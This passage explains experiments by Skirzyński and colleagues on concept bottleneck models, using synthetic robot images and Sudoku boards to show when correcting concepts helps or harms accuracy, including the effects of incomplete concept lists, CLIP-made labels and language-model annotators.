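The probability that a robot is a Glorp is 1/(1 + e^(−4.2 × score)). A robot with a closed mouth, a round body, pointy feet and knees, and none of the other listed features, has a score of 0.5 and is a Glorp with probability 89%. The same robot with flat feet has a score of −7.5 and is almost certainly a Drent. Few robots have scores as close to zero as the first one's, so a model given the correct value of every part could be right 99% of the time.

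The models see images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which the concept predictor detects knees no better than chance. Skirzyński and colleagues compared CBMs that use five different concept lists with an ordinary network, which reaches 88% accuracy. They corrected concepts only on robots where a correction had a fair chance of changing the prediction. The table shows accuracy on those robots after correcting every concept, for three sources of corrections.

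| Concept list | Before corrections | True values | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven concepts from the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Twelve that annotators would list | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| The same twelve, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Twelve written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| Twelve single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

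When the CBM uses the concepts from the rule, correcting them puts it 4 points ahead of the ordinary network. This demonstration is cleaner than the one on CUB, because a robot's body part doesn't identify its type the way a species' row of concept labels identifies the species.

The second list leaves out concepts that real annotators could easily miss too. Feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, but the training images contain only six of them. Someone who studied those images might list the six shapes and never think of "pointy". In the test set, 40% of the robots have feet of an unlisted shape, so the true answer to all six foot concepts is "no" for them. After full correction, the CBM was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others, and it was still less accurate overall than the ordinary network.

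A CEM did not solve the problem, since corrections raised its accuracy only from 85.8% to 87.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a small classifier on the CEM's foot vectors for the unlisted shapes, and it distinguished pointy from flat feet 99% of the time. A classifier trained on the vectors for the six listed shapes was only 30 to 90% accurate on the unlisted ones. The vectors therefore contained information missing from the concept list, but in a form that a label predictor trained on the listed shapes couldn't use.

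### Why true values can do harm

Correcting the CBM trained on CLIP's labels lowered its accuracy by 18 points, even though every correction was true. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the corrections with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. This changed no answers, yet accuracy on the robots concerned fell by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 points with the true values (both averaged over different numbers of corrections). Most of the harm therefore came from replacing a graded score with a fixed number, which discards any other information the score contained. That extra information is leakage, which the SkinCon experiments could only suggest as a cause. On the two lists with correct labels, every type of model gained more from the true values than from its own answers.

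Another finding from the robot images is that an expert's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how useful the expert's corrections are. The simulated expert is right 80% of the time on every concept. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, looked at larger images and was also right about 80% of the time on average. Over the first two lists, the expert's corrections recovered 42% of the gain from true values and the language model's recovered 11%. The language model was right only half the time on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two sets of knee answers, the gains swapped too.

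Human annotators also make mistakes on particular concepts, as the participants in CUB-S did when they rarely ticked "buff". Simulating an expert with the same error rate on every concept may therefore make a person's corrections look more or less useful than they would be.

In another test, Skirzyński and colleagues forced the label predictor's weight for knees to be zero or more, a rule that a practitioner might impose because both types can have knees. The true weight is negative. The constrained CBM did better on an ordinary accuracy check, without corrections, because it no longer relied on a concept it couldn't detect. However, full correction then raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the constraint.

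### Checking Sudoku boards

The second benchmark from Skirzyński and colleagues measures how much routine work a model can take over. Its generated images show completed Sudoku boards with handwritten digits, and the task is to decide whether each board is valid. The 27 concepts state whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. The model classifies the boards for which its confidence is high, with a target of 99% accuracy, and leaves the rest to a person, who can check individual concepts. The work saved is the share of boards that the model classifies minus the average share of concepts that the person checks.

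On clear images, the CBM saved 79.8% of the work with no checks and 81.9% with up to three checks on each deferred board. With unlimited checks, savings dropped to 74.5% because the label predictor still had low confidence on many boards that broke only a few rules, even when every concept was correct. An ordinary network saved 2.6%, but it was trained on only 600 boards, so part of the CBM's advantage may come from needing less data.

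When the images were blurrier, concept accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%, and the work saved without checks fell to 58.8%. On CUB and AwA2, a model can still identify a species despite a few concept errors because each species' list of concepts is redundant, but in Sudoku, a single concept wrongly marked as broken makes a valid board look invalid.

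### From generated images to real ones

Generated data can show why a CBM fails, which real datasets rarely can. The robots' labels are correct and the rule is known, so annotation errors can't explain the 15-point gap between robots with listed and unlisted feet. Adding "pointy feet" to the same CBM's concept list nearly closes the gap. On SkinCon, by contrast, a short concept list, overlapping diagnoses and labelling errors could each explain why corrections fail.

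The robot data, however, cannot show how many useful concepts CUB or SkinCon lacks, or how many of their labels are wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues say their benchmarks should be used to diagnose models, not rank them. They expect a finding to carry over to real tasks that share the mechanism behind it, but warn that the accuracies may be too high.

The robot experiments also lack CUB's main artifact. Body parts vary almost freely within each type, so a model can't infer a robot's concepts by recognising its type, and majority voting over the Glorps would give most of them false labels. The generator lets researchers choose how often each combination of parts appears, so they could build 200 types with a few atypical members each, apply majority voting, and compare a model's predictions with the true parts. This would directly measure how much of a 97% concept accuracy comes from recognising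 the type.

Skirzyński and colleagues checked one finding on real images, that corrections help CBMs trained on human labels and harm those trained on CLIP's labels. On Derm7pt, full correction raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% with the clinicians' labels. With CLIP's labels, accuracy started at 69.7%, fell to about 60% after two to five corrections, and was 68.8% after full correction. On the first 25 species of CUB, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 70.6% with the workers' original per-image answers and fell from 84.8% to 44.5% with CLIP's labels.

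The rise on CUB seems to conflict with Shin and colleagues' finding that correcting concepts with per-image labels tended to raise the species error. The difference may arise because Skirzyński and colleagues' CBM had to tell apart only 25 species instead of 200, which takes 4.6 bits of information instead of 7.6, and used all 312 attributes instead of 112. It also started from a much lower accuracy than the CBM trained on CLIP's labels, so it had more to gain. Even after full correction, it remained 14 points below that model's uncorrected 84.8%. The CUB figures come from a single training run.
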